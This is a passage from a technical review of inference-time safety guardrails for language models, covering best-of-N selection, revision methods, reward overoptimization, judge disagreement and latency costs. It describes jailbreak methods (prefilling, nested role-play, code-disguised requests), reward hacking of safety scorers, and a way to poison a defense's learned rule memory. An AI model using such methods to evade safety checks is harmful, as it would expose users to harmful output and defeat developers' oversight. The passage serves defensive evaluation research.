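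3. Substituting this distribution gives g(λ) = β·E[log Z(λ)] + λτ. For each prompt, Z(λ) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the original model's answers, and the outer E averages over prompts. The unknown distribution has dropped out, leaving only λ.
4. Minimize g. As long as some distribution has an average cost strictly below τ, the minimum equals the best value of the original problem.

The slope of g is τ − E[c], where E[c] is now the average cost under the distribution for that λ. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the average cost exactly equals the limit. (If the cost is already within the limit at λ = 0, the answer is λ = 0.)

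The average cost can only fall as λ rises. A small increase in λ multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that shrinks with its cost, which moves probability from costly answers to cheaper ones. The exact rate is

dE[c]/dλ = −(1/β)·E[Var(c)]

where Var(c) is the variance of the cost among the answers to one prompt. A variance is never negative, so the cost never goes up. If the original model gives the three responses in the table equally often and β = 1, the average cost is 1.28 at λ = 0, 0.79 at 0.6 and −0.06 at 2. This steady fall lets LARA find the right λ by binary search, testing a value and halving the range each time. The formula also shows when raising λ is useless. If all the answers to a prompt have the same cost, the variance is zero and no weight makes any difference.

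For calibration, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset. They resampled this data 10,000 times, computed λ each time, and used the 97.5th percentile as a cautious estimate. The resampling took about two minutes.

On Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of 20 answers with λ = 0 gave an average cost of −3.50 (negative costs are on the safe side). A limit of −4 required a λ of about 0.6, −4.25 required 1.7, and −4.5 required 17.4. No λ could meet a limit of −5, because that would require answers the model doesn't write often enough. LARA shares this limitation with ordinary best-of-N.

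The measured average cost stayed within every feasible limit. This is reassuring because the theory describes sampling from the adjusted distribution, while best-of-N always takes the top-scoring candidate. Chittepu and colleagues also used the calibrated score in ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q. In their model-based evaluation, all three token-level methods were less helpful than the unguided model, and best-of-20 had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among methods that don't change the model's weights. Safe RLHF, which trains with the same kind of constraint, did better still. Changing λ had little effect on the judgments of a second judge, GPT-4o-mini.

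LARA limits only the average cost over prompts and answers, so unlike InferenceGuard's budget, it sets no bound for any single query. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of 0 even though one user received a very harmful answer. LARA is better suited to a developer who wants to set the overall balance between helpfulness and caution and has another safeguard to catch the worst answers.

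### GGRO: changing what the model proposes

LARA and the filters choose better from what the model writes, but they don't make it more likely to write safe answers. GGRO, the method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (June 2026), tries to do so by controlling a small share of the answer's tokens. This makes it partly a token-steering method, but it also samples alternatives and keeps the best, like best-of-N applied to short stretches of text.

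1. The model writes until it becomes unsure of the next token. GGRO measures this by the entropy of the token probabilities, with a threshold of 1.5 in the safety tests. That is about as uncertain as an even choice among four or five tokens.
2. A reward model scores the answer so far. Its gradient gives a rough estimate, for each token in the vocabulary, of how the reward would change if that token opened the latest segment.
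3. GGRO puts the most promising token at the start of the segment, and the model writes the rest of the segment again.
4. After up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on to the next segment.

The safety test again used HEx-PHI and forced the model to begin every answer by agreeing to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 54.0% with no defense, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. On Llama-3.2-3B, with a weaker reward model, the corresponding rates were 67.8%, 65.9% and 59.4%.

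Best-of-64 sampling still returned harmful answers for about a third of the prompts. If every prompt had the 8B model's average of 46% safe answers, 64 samples would almost always include a safe one. So for those prompts, either safe answers were extremely rare or the reward model scored a harmful one higher. The second explanation is plausible because this reward model rates general quality instead of harm, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

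GGRO also has the kind of control experiment that was missing for TSA. When the model sampled alternative segments without the gradient, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%, so the gradient's direction helps beyond giving the model more attempts. The gain didn't come from refusing everything, because refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 6.0% to 3.6%, though best-of-64 did better on this measure, at 0.4%. Still, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded, and GGRO has no threshold at which it stops and refuses.

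### Revision and MetaSC

A revision can differ from the draft in every word. In the basic form, self-critique, the model answers, lists what is wrong with its answer and rewrites it. Gallego (2025), in *MetaSC*, adds a written safety specification that guides the critique and changes from one query to the next. For each query:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It reads the current specification and identifies ways in which the answer falls short of it.
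3. It rewrites the answer, using the critique and the specification.
4. Another language model, the meta-critic, reads the whole exchange and writes an improved one-sentence specification for the next query.

The initial specification was just "safety and harmless". With the largest model tested, the first update turned it into a full sentence about promoting positive dialogue, protecting people from harm and discouraging illegal or unethical activities. Later updates mostly reworded that sentence.

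MetaSC fits the definition of per-query optimization only loosely. It revises each answer once and makes its repeated improvements to the specification, across queries. It also has no numerical safety score. Gallego writes the update as maximizing reward minus a penalty for drift, but the algorithm measures neither quantity. The meta-critic's instructions always describe the previous critique and revision as insufficient, even if they were excellent, and its new specification replaces the old one without any test.

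The main experiment used 52 harmful requests inside role-play jailbreaks, with GPT-4o-mini as the meta-critic. The table gives the percentage of final answers that Llama Guard rated as safe. In the "first 10" column, the specification stopped changing after ten queries.

| Model | Safety system prompt | Fixed self-critique | MetaSC, first 10 | MetaSC, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3 405B | 81 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
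| Hermes-3 8B | 38 | 52 | 67 | 81 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 4 | 76 | 83 | 86 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 35 | 86 | 88 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33 | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 12 | 93 | 98 | 98 |

Revision clearly helps against these attacks. Even the fixed critique does far better than a system prompt on most of the models. The case for continually updating the specification is weaker. On five of the six models, freezing it after ten queries worsened results by at most three points, or about one or two of the 52 prompts. A developer could get most of the benefit by tuning the specification before deployment.

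The content of the specification may not matter much either. With Mistral-Nemo, the first update produced a sentence about personal information and cybersecurity, although the meta-critic was instructed to avoid the details of the example. The specification was still about those subjects at the tenth update, yet 86% of the answers were safe. Perhaps any detailed principle prompts a more careful critique than three vague words do. A detailed handwritten specification would have been a useful comparison.

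This experiment included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether MetaSC makes models refuse too much. Gallego also ran 80 prompts from eight safety tasks in the BiGGen benchmark, on topics such as honesty, keeping secrets and moral dilemmas. The average rating out of 5 was 4.17 with a system prompt, 4.26 with fixed self-critique and 4.46 with MetaSC. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the revised answers weren't just refusals.

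### Revision guided by a score

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (TPO; Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines revision with best-of-N. TPO samples five answers and scores them with a reward model. The language model then explains why the best answer beats the worst, turns the explanation into suggestions, and writes five new answers that follow them. TPO repeats this, usually twice, and returns the highest-scoring answer from any round. A simpler version that revised the best answer without comparing it to a rejected one gained less and added little to models that had already gone through preference training.

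With two rounds, TPO writes 15 answers. GPT-4 preferred its final answer to the best-of-30 answer in 65.2% of comparisons and to the best-of-60 answer in 57.5%. TPO also writes critiques and suggestions, so the difference in computation is smaller than the answer counts imply. The prompts were ordinary requests, without jailbreaks. Still, this is decent evidence that revision can reach answers that plain sampling rarely finds.

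Rewriting depends on a capable model. When Li and colleagues ran TPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the average reward fell with each round. They attribute this to the model's weaker ability to follow instructions, since it has to interpret the feedback and then act on it. The 8-billion-parameter Hermes model in the MetaSC tests had a similar problem, and only 52% of its answers were safe after a fixed self-critique. Best-of-N only requires the model to produce varied responses, so it suits small models better, as long as some of those responses are safe.

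### When every candidate is bad

When an attack leaves no safe draft, best-of-N returns the least bad answer, however bad it is. LARA can't detect this problem from its combined score, because if the safety cost of every candidate rises by 10, every score falls by the same amount and the choice stays the same. The remedy is to set a separate limit on the winner's safety cost and refuse if the winner exceeds it. The filter that Wachi and colleagues used leads to a refusal when it rejects all the candidates, though it can still miss a harmful answer.

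Revision has a better chance of recovering because the critique changes what the model reads before it writes again, which can raise p in the formula. It may be especially useful against prefilling, since the rewritten answer starts without the forced opening unless the attacker can prefill the revision too. However, the jailbreak is usually still in the context when the model writes its critique, and a model that didn't recognize the request as harmful the first time may not do so the second time. A score doesn't necessarily fix this. If all five of TPO's first answers are harmful, the method still asks the model to explain what is good about one of them, and the next round may produce a more polished harmful answer.

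Some designs revise only some answers. *SafeBehavior* (2025) describes a system that accepts or rejects an answer when its safety score is clear and sends it for revision only when the score falls in a middle range. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), the model pauses partway through an answer to check whether the text so far is harmful. If it is, the model backs up and writes something safer. This catches a bad answer before it is finished, but the model is judging its own text. Against a strong jailbreak, it seems safer to have a separate classifier check the final revision and to refuse the request if the revision fails.

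## When the safety score is wrong or the inputs are unfamiliar

A safety score can fail in three ways. It may misjudge harm, for example by rating a polite explanation of a scam as safe. Optimizing responses against the score may make such errors more common, because it favors any response that scores well, including harmful ones wrongly rated as safe. Developers may also have fitted the score on prompts unlike those users now send, so it makes more errors in use than it did in testing.

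Searching over many answers can make a classifier's mistakes much more likely to reach the user. Suppose a classifier wrongly passes 1% of a model's answers to some harmful request, and a reward model for helpfulness happens to rank those answers highest. If the model answers once, the user gets one of them 1% of the time. If the guardrail samples 75 answers, discards those the classifier flags and returns the one the reward model ranks highest among the rest, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^75, or 53%, even though the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

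### Errors that exist before any search

Saglam and Kalogerias point out that the Moderation API, which guides TSA, can give a refusal a high harm score if it repeats the harmful request. Llama 3.1-8B may therefore have refused some of the 218 jailbreak prompts with flagged answers from the start. For those prompts, TSA would have lowered the score just by making the refusal vaguer. The published counts don't show how many such prompts there were.

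The opposite error, a low score for a harmful answer, matters more. The API's categories cover harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They don't cover copyright, privacy or false information, which are among the 14 kinds of harm for which Tran and colleagues trained separate barriers. An answer that spreads a false rumor could score near zero, and TSA would return it unchanged.

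Cruder judges make larger errors. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) grades answers in two ways. One method counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The other has GPT-4o-mini rate the harm from 1 to 10 and counts ratings of 7 or more. DeepInception's nested role-play attack on an undefended Qwen2.5-7B had a success rate of 78.0% by the phrase list and 14.6% by GPT-4o-mini. Presumably many of the answers were harmless stories. The phrase list can also miss harmful answers, because it includes "creativity" and "legally", and any answer containing either word counts as a refusal. Hu and Hooi sensibly treat the GPT-4o-mini rating as their main measure.

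### More reward, worse answers

Overoptimization means improving a proxy score so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Wang, Lin and colleagues demonstrated it in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (February 2026) using ARGS, which adds a weighted reward to each candidate token's log-probability. They ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B with weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, using 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared 300 of the answers with the unguided model's answers to the same prompts.

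ARGS showed no overoptimization at a weight of 0.5. At higher weights, the average reward went up, but GPT-4 rated the guided answer at least as good as the unguided one in fewer than 40% of comparisons (the win-tie rate). GPT-4 must therefore have preferred the unguided answer more than 60% of the time.

Wang and colleagues distinguish overoptimization from over-steering, where an excessive weight breaks the text and also lowers the reward. A developer who watches only the reward would notice over-steering but would mistake overoptimization for progress.

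One remedy is to cap the reward that any token can receive. Suppose the reward has a weight of 1, a natural next token has a reward of 1, and a strange one has a reward of 8. Without a cap, ARGS picks the strange token unless the model assigns it less than about 1/1,100 (e^-7) of the natural token's probability. With a cap of 2, ARGS picks the strange token only if its probability is more than about 37% (1/e) of the natural token's.

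Capping the reward at 5 or 2 lowered the measured reward but gave better win-tie rates than uncapped ARGS at the larger weights. With a cap of 2, Wang and colleagues saw no overoptimization even at high weights. They also prove that, for rewards between zero and the cap, the divergence from the original model is at most proportional to the cap times the weight. The cap therefore limits the damage each scoring error can do, although it doesn't correct the errors.

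The cost is that every reward above the cap looks the same. On SHP, the dataset of Reddit questions, controlled decoding had an average reward of 3.10 without a cap and 2.96 with one, barely above the unguided model's 2.95. (ARGS lost nothing there, with 3.26 uncapped and 3.29 capped.) Wang and colleagues therefore prefer a smooth threshold. They replace the reward r with

B·σ(a(r − m))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, B is the maximum reward, a sets how sharp the threshold is, and m is the threshold, which they compute separately for each prompt. Rewards well below m become almost zero and rewards well above it become almost B. This raised the average reward on SHP to 3.37 for controlled decoding and 3.40 for ARGS. Against the unshaped versions, the win-tie rate averaged 66.8%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the gains are real. That evidence is fairly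 weak, because a method that tied half its comparisons and won only 17% would score about the same.

Many safety guardrails already have something like a cap. TSA gains nothing by pushing a score further below 0.1, and BarrierSteer leaves an activation alone if every barrier rates it as safe. These caps limit how hard the guardrail optimizes the score, but a search that continues until an answer passes still selects for the score's errors. Suppose 5% of attempts produce a safe answer and 1% produce a harmful answer that the score misses. One in six of the answers that pass is harmful. The score becomes less reliable when a stronger jailbreak makes safe answers rarer, which is also when the guardrail is most needed. If the share of safe answers falls to 0.1% and the missed share stays at 1%, ten in eleven of the answers that pass are harmful.

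### Overoptimization in best-of-N

In best-of-N, increasing N has a similar effect to increasing the weight on the score in methods that have one. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Dubois and colleagues that results got worse beyond N = 16 when a quarter of the reward model's training labels were wrong. People also disagree about a quarter of the time when they compare real answers.

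Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, attribute the effect to the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's value, and similarly, the highest-scoring of many answers often has a score that is too high.

Their analysis ranks all the answers a model might give by score, so that each has a percentile u between 0 and 1. On average, best-of-N returns an answer at percentile N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for one sample and 0.98 for 64. As N grows, the result depends more and more on the true quality of the very highest-scoring answers. Suppose true quality equals u up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it, because the score is wrong about those answers. The average true quality is then

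N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1)

This is 0.45 with one sample, peaks at 0.62 with four, and falls to 0.39 with 16 and 0.04 with 64. The average score rises with each increase in samples.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, true quality has at most one peak or trough as N grows. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but that name overstates the result, which also allows quality to improve indefinitely. If there is a single peak, a developer can look for it. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best N from a sample of answers that have both the ordinary score and a trusted one. For a safety guardrail, the trusted scores would have to come from people or from a judge too expensive to run on every query.

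Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on problems with known answers, so the result doesn't depend on a judge. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

One remedy is to penalize unfamiliar answers. A small network is trained on typical answers to reproduce the reward model's internal features. It makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the system subtracts a weighted version of this error from the reward. At N = 512, accuracy rose to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. The network was trained only on GSM8K, so the gain on BigBench-Hard shows that the penalty also carries over to unfamiliar tasks. However, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did better on BigBench-Hard, at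 22.1%.

The penalty could backfire in a safety guardrail, because under a successful jailbreak the model's typical answer is harmful and a refusal is unusual. Whether the penalty would favor the harmful answer depends on which answers the developer used to train the network. Yu and colleagues ran their main tests on reasoning problems, not jailbreaks.

The clearest test with an explicit safety score comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, published in November, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short movements at a time. A verifier simulated each movement and scored its safety and its progress on the task. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the verifier's simulation, then checked the choices with an accurate simulation.

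A robot can make an unsafe choice because the verifier predicts the violation but gives more weight to progress, or because the verifier misses the violation. To isolate the misses, Khattar and colleagues kept only the movements that the verifier predicted to be safe and chose the one with the most progress. When the predicted positions of objects were noisy, unsafe choices in the same saved situations rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. No filter that relies on the verifier's own predictions can catch these choices. Wachi and colleagues found the same problem in text, where harmful answers that passed Llama Guard outranked safe ones.

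More search still helped slightly overall. Across all 60 tasks and three types of verifier error, going from one candidate to 75 lowered the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, it fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed about four fifths of the possible gain. Results got worse on some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks near simulated people, with one type of error, going from 30 candidates to 75 raised violations from 10% to 18%. But that increase is only from five runs to nine out of 50, and Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups because they showed the effect.

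Khalaf et al. and Khattar et al. also tried soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring candidates a greater chance. In the robot tests with 75 candidates, this method cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for one type of error, but no single setting worked best for every type.

### Grading with the score that guided the search

If the same score guides a search and grades its results, the evaluation can't detect overoptimization. TSA uses the Moderation API for both. On four of the five models, the highest final rating for any jailbreak prompt was 0.100 or less, so the zeros in the results mostly reflect the stopping rule. If TSA had changed some answers in ways that made the API miss their harm, the evaluation would have counted them as successes.

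In an experiment by Wachi and colleagues, every answer the system returned had passed Llama Guard, so grading with Llama Guard would have found none of the harmful answers that a separate classifier caught.

An independent judge for TSA should read both the request and the answer. It could then distinguish four kinds of output that a single harm rating groups together: refusals, useful harmless answers, harmful answers that the API misses, and gibberish. The judge should also be trained on different data from the API, or it may repeat the API's mistakes. For Llama, people could judge the answers themselves, since only 218 jailbreak prompts went through the search.

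Other evaluations are partly circular. For BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier both to label the training responses and to grade the results. The search never queries that classifier, so this is less of a problem than in TSA. But if the classifier wrongly rates some kind of harmful answer as safe, the barriers learn to allow it and the evaluation doesn't count it as harmful. Hu and Hooi use one model to detect harmful answers at runtime and another to grade the results. They argue that this rules out optimizing against the grader, but both models use the same scoring instructions and threshold, so they may well share some errors.

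### When two judges disagree

A second judge may disagree with the first, leaving it unclear which to trust. Chittepu and colleagues found such a disagreement when testing LARA, which scores answers by helpfulness minus a weight λ times their safety cost. When they raised λ in best-of-N, answers became safer but less helpful according to dedicated reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of both qualities, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed little.

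They then measured how closely each judge's helpfulness ratings correlated with its own harmlessness ratings, across all methods and values of λ. The correlation was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini, which means that one rating accounts for about half the variation in the other. For the dedicated models it was 0.13, so one rating accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a general impression of how good an answer is. Such a judge's scores would hardly change when a method trades one quality for the other, so they recommend the dedicated models for measuring the trade-off. This is plausible, but the correlations don't show which judge is right, because the two qualities may really go together in these answers. For example, a response that declines to help with a crime and suggests a legal alternative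 is both more helpful and less harmful than a rambling, half-compliant one.

The dedicated models also aren't fully independent of LARA. They come from the same research project as BeaverTails, the dataset on which Chittepu and colleagues trained LARA's reward and cost models. A higher λ might mostly change features of the text that this family of models has learned to associate with harm. In that case, scores from the dedicated models would improve while an outside judge would find almost no improvement, and overoptimization would produce the same pattern.

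Their other results give some support to this reading. With the token-level methods ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, GPT-4o-mini did judge responses to be more harmless as λ rose. It can therefore detect the effect of λ when the effect is large enough, and best-of-20 may not have changed the answers much. People could settle the question by rating the responses to prompts where a higher λ changed which response was chosen.

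### Unfamiliar inputs

Even a score that works well in testing may fail on new kinds of input. AdaSteer, which steers hidden activations in directions fitted on a small calibration set, may be an example. It helped considerably on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, but on HarmBench's 400 direct requests it did slightly worse than no defense:

| Defense on Llama 3.1-8B | Direct requests flagged | Median harm score |
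|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.004 |
| SmoothLLM | 13 | 0.001 |
| AdaSteer | 22 | 0.017 |
| RESTA | 25 | 0.006 |
| TSA | 0 | 0.001 |

Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the extra flagged answers to AdaSteer's fixed calibration data and to RESTA's reliance on the fragility of adversarial suffixes, which direct requests don't contain. But differences of five and eight prompts out of 400 could easily be chance. The rise in AdaSteer's median score is better evidence of a change, since a few unlucky prompts can't produce it. Even so, the new median of 0.017 is still very low. RESTA has no fitted directions, so its extra flagged answers, if they aren't due to chance, more likely come from noise that disrupts refusals the model would otherwise have given.

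Chittepu and colleagues warn of a similar problem in LARA, whose λ may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those in use. Suppose λ gives an average cost of −4 in calibration. If a tenth of the prompts in use are jailbreaks whose answers have an average cost of 10, the overall average rises to −2.6. As a precaution, they suggest their high-percentile estimate of λ from resampled calibration prompts, a heuristic they don't analyze. Resampling protects against an unlucky sample of prompts, but if the calibration set contains no jailbreaks, no resample will contain any. Calibrating on a mixture with more attacks than the developer expects would address the mismatch more directly.

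Experiments have covered some kinds of unfamiliar input much better than others. Tests on new harmful behaviors are the most convincing, since BarrierSteer remained effective on behaviors and categories of harm outside its training data.

There is less evidence on new types of attack. BarrierSteer's main test reused the attack methods from its training. The only new attack was an adaptive one, so its results can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of deliberate design. Training on eight methods and testing on the ninth would isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

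Wang and colleagues trained a value function on SHP and tested it on prompts from two new sources, HH-RLHF and HarmfulQA, the second of which is a collection of malicious questions. Their shaped reward gave the highest average reward on both, but the reward model that had supplied the training scores also graded the answers. The test therefore shows that the value function can still predict the reward model's scores on new prompts, but not that those scores are right.

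The main experiments on these guardrails include no separate results for languages other than English or for attacks spread over a long conversation. Hu and Hooi leave multi-turn attacks to future work. SaP maintained its scores on the conversations in MT-Bench, but MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary answers. These gaps are serious for methods that read hidden activations, because an activation depends on everything earlier in the conversation. A barrier trained on answers to single English prompts could be much less accurate after fifty turns.

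### Learning rules from past attacks

A guardrail could also keep learning after deployment. Hu and Hooi's system, published in August 2026, stores written rules about attacks that have succeeded. It doesn't run a search for each query, but like MetaSC it carries what it has learned from one query to the next. For each prompt:

1. A language model labels the prompt's attack format, such as nested role-play, and ignores its topic.
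2. The system retrieves up to two stored rules that fit the format.
3. Based on these rules, it decides whether to answer normally, refuse softly or refuse outright.
4. The model responds under that instruction.
5. A judge rates the response from 1 to 10 for harm. If the rating is 7 or more and the prompt looked like an attack, the system writes a rule about the format and stores it.

In one example, a prompt asked for a story whose characters write further stories, in which the innermost characters discuss how to exploit software vulnerabilities. The model complied, so the system stored a rule against nested role-play that asks for harmful instructions. When a later prompt used the same format to ask about giving children access to firearms, the model refused.

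The experiments started with an empty memory. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, attack success fell to nearly zero after the first 20 prompts of each attack type. On Qwen2.5-7B, the CodeChameleon attack, which disguises requests as encrypted code, succeeded 57.0% of the time with no defense. Its success rate was 18.3% with AutoDefense, which has no memory, and 1.4% with the rules. Accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K changed by at most about two points.

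Hu and Hooi report a success rate of 0.1% for three of the four attacks on Gemini and state that early successes count toward it. But a single success among the benchmark's 520 prompts would give a rate of 0.19%. The large reduction is probably real, but the exact figures need an explanation.

The approach works because a new attack often produces a familiar kind of harmful answer. Even if a classifier wasn't trained on attacks that use nested stories, a judge can still recognize instructions for breaking into a computer. But if the judge misses the harmful answer, the system learns nothing from the attack, so its memory can't make up for a wrong safety score.

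The memory also makes the system more cautious. Hu and Hooi write in their abstract that over-refusal doesn't increase as the memory grows, but in their own test it rose from 3.6% to 9.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. They attribute the increase to the step that labels attack formats, which mislabels questions such as how to kill a process as attacks. This explanation is incomplete, because a wrong label has no effect until the memory contains a rule to apply.

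A more serious risk is that someone could corrupt the memory, since every user's prompts can change it. An attacker could put harmful requests into a common format, such as a request to edit code, until the system learns to refuse that format for everybody. The language model that rewrites existing rules reads the harmful response first, so an attacker might also be able to plant text that weakens a good rule. Even without an attacker, one mistaken harm rating could create a bad rule that affects many later users. The system removes duplicates and limits each format to four rules, but it has no way to remove bad rules or resolve conflicts between rules. Hu and Hooi did not test the system with a corrupted memory. Testing each new rule on harmless prompts before storing it would catch rules that cause too many refusals, and requiring failures from several users before adding a rule would make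 it harder for one person to plant one.

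## Latency and computing cost

A second judge or a longer search can reduce some of these errors, but both take time and computing power. The average extra cost of a guardrail per query is

c + p·n·(m·g + s·h)

The check run on every query uses compute c, p is the share of queries that trigger a search, and n is the average number of rounds per search. Each round takes m model passes, each using compute g, and s scorer calls, each using compute h.

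Suppose a guardrail checks every answer in 0.1 seconds and 2% of the answers trigger a search. Each search generates two rounds of five new answers, and each answer takes 2 seconds to write and 0.1 seconds to score. One search uses 2 × 5 × 2.1 = 21 seconds of machine time, so the guardrail adds an average of 0.1 + 0.02 × 21 = 0.52 seconds of machine time per query.

That average of 0.52 extra seconds measures total computing, which determines the developer's bill. Users' waiting times are different because a server can write and score the five answers in a round at the same time, so a search might take only 4.2 seconds. About 98% of users would then wait an extra 0.1 seconds, and 2% would wait an extra 4.3 seconds.

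A guardrail can delay the first word of an answer even when it hardly changes the total time. Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, but a guardrail that scores complete answers has to hold back the text until it has checked the whole answer. If an answer takes six seconds to write, the user sees nothing for six seconds, even if the question was harmless. TSA and best-of-N have this problem, and so does SEAT, which chooses among its branches at the end. BarrierSteer follows a single text and can show each token immediately after checking it.

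### Where TSA's time goes

Saglam and Kalogerias timed TSA on a machine with two RTX A6000 workstation GPUs, using 128-token answers. These are the average times per search on the jailbreak prompts:

| Model | Total (s) | Without the moderation service (s) | Service's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.1 | 10.2 | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.3 | 25.4 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12.2 | 10.5 | 14% |
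| Phi-3.5-mini | 12.4 | 9.8 | 21% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 21.1 | 13.7 | 35% |

On Llama, replacing the moderation service with a local classifier that took no time would cut TSA's wait only from 12.2 seconds to 10.5. These figures, from the TSA paper, don't support its claim that the moderation service, rather than the model, is the main limit on speed. The claim may mean that faster GPUs can't speed up calls to an outside service, which is true, but a developer who wants a faster TSA should start by reducing the number and length of the answers it generates.

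A typical search on Llama needs ten answers: the draft, eight noisy answers, and a new answer after the step. If the server generates the noisy answers in parallel, the user waits for about three answers in a row. Generating them alongside the draft would reduce the wait to two, but the server would then generate nine answers instead of one for every harmless query. If writing time grows in proportion to length, a 300-token answer would take about 25 seconds on Llama, plus the time for calls to the service.

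### How many prompts enter the search

The times above apply only to prompts that enter the search. Saglam and Kalogerias count 218 such prompts among the 2,000 jailbreak prompts on Llama, which gives an average of 1.3 seconds per prompt. But 218 is the number of prompts whose answers the API flagged as harmful, while the search starts at a score of 0.1 whether or not the API flags the answer. An unflagged answer can score above 0.1. For example, one from GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.270.

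On the 400 direct requests, TSA lowered Llama's average score from 0.055 to 0.009, a total fall of about 18 points. The highest score before the search was 0.706, so no single score could fall by more than that. By this rough count, ignoring small random differences between runs, the responses to at least 26 prompts must have changed, although the API had flagged only 17.

Scores on the jailbreak prompts fell by about 188 points in total. If only 218 prompts accounted for this, their scores fell by 0.86 on average, which is possible but unlikely because the highest score was 0.951. More than 218 prompts probably contributed.

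The amount of computing TSA needs depends on how many drafts start a search. With 218 searches of one round each, it generates 1,962 extra answers on top of the 2,000 drafts, which roughly doubles the computing needed for the drafts alone. Twice as many searches would triple it. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer jailbreaks, and if 1% of drafts started a one-round search, the extra answers would add only about 9%.

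### The cost of correcting single tokens

Tran and colleagues timed SaP and BarrierSteer on Qwen2-1.5B, running one query at a time on an H200, a fast data-center GPU. They counted only tokens that triggered a correction. The last two columns show their figures scaled to a 300-token answer. These delays are added to the normal generation time.

| Method | Per corrected token (ms) | Every token corrected (s) | One in ten corrected (s) |
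|---|---|---|---|
| SaP, 100 steps | 190.67 | 57.2 | 5.7 |
| SaP, 1 step | 139.97 | 42.0 | 4.2 |
| BarrierSteer, solver | 33.77 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| BarrierSteer, closed form | 2.40 | 0.72 | 0.07 |

In the two SaP rows, cutting the number of steps from 100 to one saves only 51 milliseconds, so each step takes about half a millisecond and some 139 milliseconds are spent outside the steps. The 100 steps therefore account for only about a quarter of SaP's running time, although Tran and colleagues attribute its slowness to gradient descent. The rest is presumably software overhead, which a better implementation might remove, so BarrierSteer's 79-fold advantage is partly due to SaP's slow code. Without the overhead, SaP's 100 steps would still take about 21 times as long as BarrierSteer's closed-form correction.

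The last column also leaves out the time spent checking tokens that need no correction, which is c in the formula. Evaluating BarrierSteer's four barriers takes about 0.9 milliseconds. If one token in ten needs correcting, checking the other 270 adds 0.24 seconds, more than three times as much as the corrections. The closed-form version computes the gradient during the check, and the two together take 2.21 of its 2.40 milliseconds. If it does this for every token, the answer takes 0.67 seconds longer, which is nearly the same delay as if every token needed correcting, so correcting fewer tokens saves little time.

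The gap between the methods is smaller for whole answers. Generating the answers to HarmBench's direct requests took 35.3 seconds in total with no defense, 39.4 with closed-form BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP. BarrierSteer added 12% to the running time, and SaP added 16 times as much. This ratio is lower than 79, probably because BarrierSteer spends most of its extra time on checks.

The closed form saves more time as a developer adds more barriers. In a test with smaller barrier networks, increasing the number of barriers from 4 to 60 raised the solver's time per corrected token from 25 to 275 milliseconds. The time for the closed form, which first merges the barriers into one, rose from 1.3 to 8.8 milliseconds.

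### Making the search cheaper

A trigger spares harmless queries the search, and early stopping shortens the search for the rest. SEAT has only the second. Tan and colleagues compared its running time with ordinary decoding on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | SEAT (s) | Ordinary decoding (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 31.4 | 22.8 |
| Harmless but harmful-looking | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Harmful | 22.7 | 24.6 |
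| Mixture (70%, 20%, 10%) | 29.2 | 23.3 |

SEAT is faster than an unprotected model on harmful prompts because it stops partway through and refuses. It delays responses to harmless questions because it always generates four branches. TSA delays harmful drafts more than harmless ones, which usually need one extra call to the moderation service.

The mixture takes only 25% longer because SEAT generates its branches in parallel. Batching shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. Generating four branches with a 7-billion-parameter model and scoring each with a 1-billion-parameter reward model takes about 4.6 times as much computation as generating a single answer the length of one branch.

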